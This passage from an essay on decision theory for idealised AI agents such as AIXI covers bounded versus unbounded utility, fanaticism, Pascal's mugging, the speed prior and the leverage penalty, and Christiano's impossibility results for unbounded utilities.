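Beckstead and Thomas give a further argument against timidity. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 0.1 chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. A change to the rules makes a win save 10,000 lives in 99 per cent of cases and 999 in the rest. The next change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the ticket has a 0.099 chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If the ticket wins, each change saves one fewer life in the unlikely case and ten times as many in the likely one. Someone with bounded utility has to reject one of the changes, presumably once the larger number is so large that multiplying it by ten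 adds almost no value.

Bounded value can also make a decision depend on events far away. With the utility function N/(N + 10^9) from the discussion of bounded rewards, saving a billion lives is worth 0.5 if nobody else has been saved. If a trillion people have already been saved in another galaxy, saving a billion more is worth about a millionth. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that the importance of helping the world's poorest people should depend on what has happened in other galaxies.

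Recklessness also has problems, because it makes some gambles better than every payoff they can produce. For any payoff x₀, a reckless theory guarantees that there is a payoff x₁ so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for certain, a payoff x₂ so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. These payoffs can be combined into one gamble that pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, and x_n with probability 1/2^n. The gamble is at least as good as its 1/2^n chance of x_n alone, which is better than x_(n−1) for certain. This holds for every n, so whatever the player wins, they would rather have kept the gamble.

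### The case for taking long shots

Wilkinson argues that we should accept something very close to recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first will certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The second researches a form of computing that might, in the distant future, support infinitely many happy lives, but the chance that the donation makes this happen could be as low as 1 in 10^100. Expected value theory favours the research if value grows in proportion to the number of happy lives, and would still do so if that number were finite but large enough.

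Wilkinson admits this verdict is counterintuitive, but he doubts that intuition is reliable for such small probabilities. He cites studies in which jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000. In another study, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

His positive arguments don't assume expected value theory. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must turn down attractive exchanges like those the devil offers. They must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings will depend on events they can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. They may even know that they would prefer the long shot whatever they learned about ancient Egypt, yet not prefer it before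 learning anything.

One traditional defence of maximising expected utility is that it works best in the long run, because average winnings tend towards their expected value. Kosonen gives a counterexample. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a biased coin. Tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of agory, while heads brings an enormous number of happy planets. Even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers, the chance of a single heads is one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). With enough planets at stake, accepting every time maximises expected utility, but it almost certainly leads to a billion years of agony, so refusing is almost certainly the better policy in the long run. This objection doesn't affect Wilkinson's arguments, because they don't rely on long-run averages.

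But they give little guidance for a version of AIXI with unbounded utility. Fanaticism compares a guaranteed payoff with a single long shot, whereas by de Blanc's theorem every option has infinite or undefined expected utility for such an agent. Even an agent willing to take long shots needs its expected-utility sums to converge. One way to achieve this without bounding utility is to change the prior so that probabilities fall fast enough as payoffs grow.

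### A penalty for running time

Schmidhuber (2002) thought that Solomonoff's prior was too permissive because it allows the program that generates the data to use unlimited time and memory. He proposed a speed prior, which gives less weight to data that take a long time to compute. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse this prior and a variant with a simpler formula:

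$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-L(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Doubling the running time reduces a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's original prior differs only in using 2^-2L(p) in place of 2^-L(p). Filan and colleagues prove that under the variant, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t.

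This limits the effect of a payoff that a program has to compute step by step. Suppose a program must run for at least N steps before it can deliver N units, perhaps because it has to simulate N lives one after another. Its weighted payoff is then at most

$$\frac{2^{-L}}{N} \times N = 2^{-L}$$

Kraft's inequality implies that these weighted payoffs add up to at most 1 if the programs are self-delimiting. The six-state Turing machine from the earlier example had a weighted payoff of more than 2↑↑↑5 × 2^-56 when its payoff equalled its running time. The weighted payoff falls to 2^-56 under the speed prior.

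After the agent has observed a history, the limit depends on how long that history took to compute. Suppose the ordinary explanation takes t₀ steps to print the history, and the payout program is d bits longer and needs N further steps to deliver N units. Relative to the ordinary explanation, its weighted payoff is

$$2^{-d}\,\frac{t_0\,N}{t_0+N} \;<\; 2^{-d}\,t_0$$

The mugger can't exceed this limit by naming a larger number. But a program needs at least one step for each bit it prints, so t₀ is at least n, and the limit rises as the history gets longer. If t₀ is a trillion, the limit is about 931 units when d is 30, which is easily enough to justify paying 5, and below 10^-18 units when d is 100.

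The calculation assumes that all N units arrive at the end. If one unit arrives at each step, the agent may collect some of them even if the program's later output has very little weight. Counting from an empty history, the k-th unit has weight of about 2^-L/k, so the weighted total is about 2^-L × ln N. If N is a tower of twos, its logarithm is still enormous, so the protection fails. Dividing by the square of the running time would solve this particular problem, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum.

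The penalty also doesn't help if large payoffs are quick to produce. A program can print the number 2^100 in binary in about 100 steps. If the agent's utility is the number it sees, the payoff is 2^100. Stating the exponent takes about 12 bits and the running time adds about 7 more, so the weighted payoff is about 2^81, ignoring constants. This grows without limit as the exponent increases. De Blanc's theorem may not cover the speed prior, because no one can compute a general lower bound on a program's weight without a bound on its running time. But expected utility can still diverge, as this example shows.

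A running-time penalty also affects what the agent believes about ordinary matters. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky called the idea a hack that solves the problem, but questioned whether explanations that take more computation are less likely to be true. Small lights on a painted backdrop would take much less computation to produce than real galaxies, so an agent whose prior includes this penalty might conclude that the galaxies are fake.

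The strength of this objection depends on how much extra code a convincing backdrop needs. If simulating real galaxies takes 10^60 times as many steps as simulating a backdrop, dividing by running time is equivalent to adding about 199 bits to the real-galaxy program. Real galaxies remain the more probable explanation if the backdrop needs more than 199 bits of extra code. A detailed set of telescope images might well require that much. However, a program could contain the true laws of physics and skip everything that nobody observes, which might need much less.

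Quantum physics is a harder case. On an ordinary computer, the known general methods for exactly simulating k interacting two-state particles take about 2^k steps, which means a penalty of k bits under this prior. A gram of water contains about 10^23 atoms. Almost any faster imitation of the water would therefore be more probable than an exact quantum simulation, even if the imitation's program were far longer.

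The speed prior still learns well in worlds that are quick to compute. Filan and colleagues consider deterministic sequences for which the time needed to print n bits grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They prove that the number of errors made by a predictor based on the variant grows at most in proportion to log n. Solomonoff's prior has a fixed limit on errors, but it is uncomputable, whereas an algorithm can approximate the speed prior to any accuracy. Their algorithm for the variant takes doubly exponential time, which is too slow to use in practice.

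### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different penalty in response to Yudkowsky's original post. If one person's decision determines the fate of N people, very few of those people can be in that person's position. *Pascal's Muggle* allows for up to ten people sharing responsibility for an outcome and up to ten decisions that largely determine each person's fate, so a randomly chosen person has at most a 100 in N chance of being in such a position. Yudkowsky calls this kind of penalty, of roughly 1/N, a leverage penalty.

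Suppose the mugger offers to save N lives, and the agent has evidence that is B times as likely if he is telling the truth as if he isn't. As long as the resulting probability is small, it is about B/N, and the expected number of lives saved is

$$\frac{B}{N} \times N = B$$

N cancels out, so the mugger can't make his offer more attractive by naming a larger number, only by providing better evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, he opens a burning hole in the sky, which the agent considers at least a billion times as likely if he is honest as if he is lying. The expected benefit of paying is then at least a billion lives, whether he has promised to save 3↑↑↑3 people or 3↑↑↑4.

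Even without evidence, the penalty leaves an expected benefit of one life for five dollars, which would still be a good bargain. A mugger could then ask for a penny and offer to save 3↑↑↑3/500 people. There is also an infinite series of possible offers, each of which contributes about one life, so their sum diverges. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity:

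$$\sum_N 2^{-K(N)} \times \frac{1}{N} \times N = \sum_N 2^{-K(N)} \le 1$$

At ordinary scales, evidence can overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within reach could support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that this future depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at around 10^-68, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to offset. The eyes deliver a megabit per second, so they supply that many bits in less than a thousandth of a second.

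No such evidence could make a promise to save a googolplex people credible. By Yudkowsky's generous estimate, the evidence a person can take in during a century can't favour one hypothesis over another by more than 10^(10^26) to 1. That is far short of a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100). The agent must therefore remain certain that the mugger is lying, even if it sees the sky on fire.

The same applies to scientific evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of observations. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. A colleague who applies the leverage penalty calculates that humanity would then be in an extraordinarily influential position, and so rejects the equations no matter what telescopes observe.

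Evidence that can't change the agent's beliefs can still change its actions. After the sky opens, the agent pays the five dollars because the expected benefit is a billion lives, although it is almost completely certain that it will save nobody. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspicious. He would also pay, but he would question whether the mugger's claim should have had such a tiny prior probability. He admits that this isn't logically coherent, and attributes it to having limited computing power. AIXI has no such limits and no procedure for revising its prior, so it can't respond this way. Yudkowsky offers no better proposal and describes the problem as wide open.

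The penalty is also hard to apply to AIXI. A program produces percepts and doesn't have to specify how many people exist in the world behind them. The mugger could promise AIXI itself N steps of reward, without involving anyone else. Counting steps instead of people wouldn't solve this. The penalty would then assume that the agent is unlikely to be at the one step that determines the next N, but AIXI's record has an exact length, so there is no uncertainty about which step it has reached.

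Some people accept extreme scepticism about large payoffs in order to refuse muggers. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that penalising large payoffs in the prior is the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet. The post concedes that this doesn't eliminate recklessness entirely, since the agent could still take some long-shot gambles.

### Why changing the prior is not enough

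A penalty on the prior changes the agent's beliefs but not its preferences. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano, 2022) shows that unbounded utilities make those preferences inconsistent under three weak assumptions. The first is that the agent never prefers A to B and B to A at the same time. The second is that outcomes can go on improving forever, with each one worth more than double the one before it. The third is that replacing every part of a gamble with something better improves the whole gamble (a form of dominance).

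A simple game shows the contradiction. Fair coin tosses determine a prize of 0, 3, 9, 27 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Before the player learns the result, the host offers to replace each prize with an even chance of the next larger prize or nothing.

| Prize | Probability | Replacement | Average value of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 3 | 1.5 |
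| 3 | 1/4 | 0 or 9 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1/8 | 0 or 27 | 13.5 |
| 27 | 1/16 | 0 or 81 | 40.5 |

Every replacement is better than the prize it replaces, so by dominance the new game is better than the old one. In the new game, the chance of winning 3 is half of 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of winning 9 is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and the chances of the other prizes follow the same pattern. This makes the new game identical to the old one, so the player would have to prefer the game to itself.

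If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, an even weaker form of dominance leads to a contradiction. It requires only that a combination of gambles is better than nothing if each gamble is, and worse than nothing if each gamble is. Suppose a game has prizes of 3, −9, 27, −81 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is bad on average, so the game is worse than nothing. If we instead leave the first prize alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every part is good on average, so the game is better than nothing.

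Christiano considers bounded utilities by far the easiest solution. Ignoring small probabilities violates dominance even for gambles with finitely many parts, because mixing gambles can push an outcome below the threshold and reverse a preference. For someone committed to unbounded utilities, he finds it most appealing to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* defends the less drastic position that unbounded utility seems acceptable as long as extreme outcomes are improbable enough to keep expected utilities finite. Beliefs that meet this condition still meet it after the agent mixes finitely many of them or learns something that had a probability above zero. The penalties on the prior aim to make extreme outcomes improbable enough to meet the condition.

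But an agent with such a prior must give zero probability to playing a game like the one in the first table. That game has infinite expected value, and infinity times any positive probability, even 2^-1000, is still infinity. The agent could watch the host toss the coin and pay out prizes for years without ever believing the stated rules. Christiano thinks realistic agents who consider unbounded utilities possible should give such games some positive probability, in which case the expected utility of everything they do could be infinite.

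The penalty also has to match the agent's utility function. The combined penalty for leverage and complexity gives a finite sum if utility is proportional to the number of people saved. If utility grows with the square of that number, each term becomes 2^-K(N) × N, and the sum diverges again. The designer would then need a harsher penalty, so two agents with the same observations would have to hold different beliefs because their utility functions differed. An agent with bounded utility doesn't need to adjust its beliefs this way.
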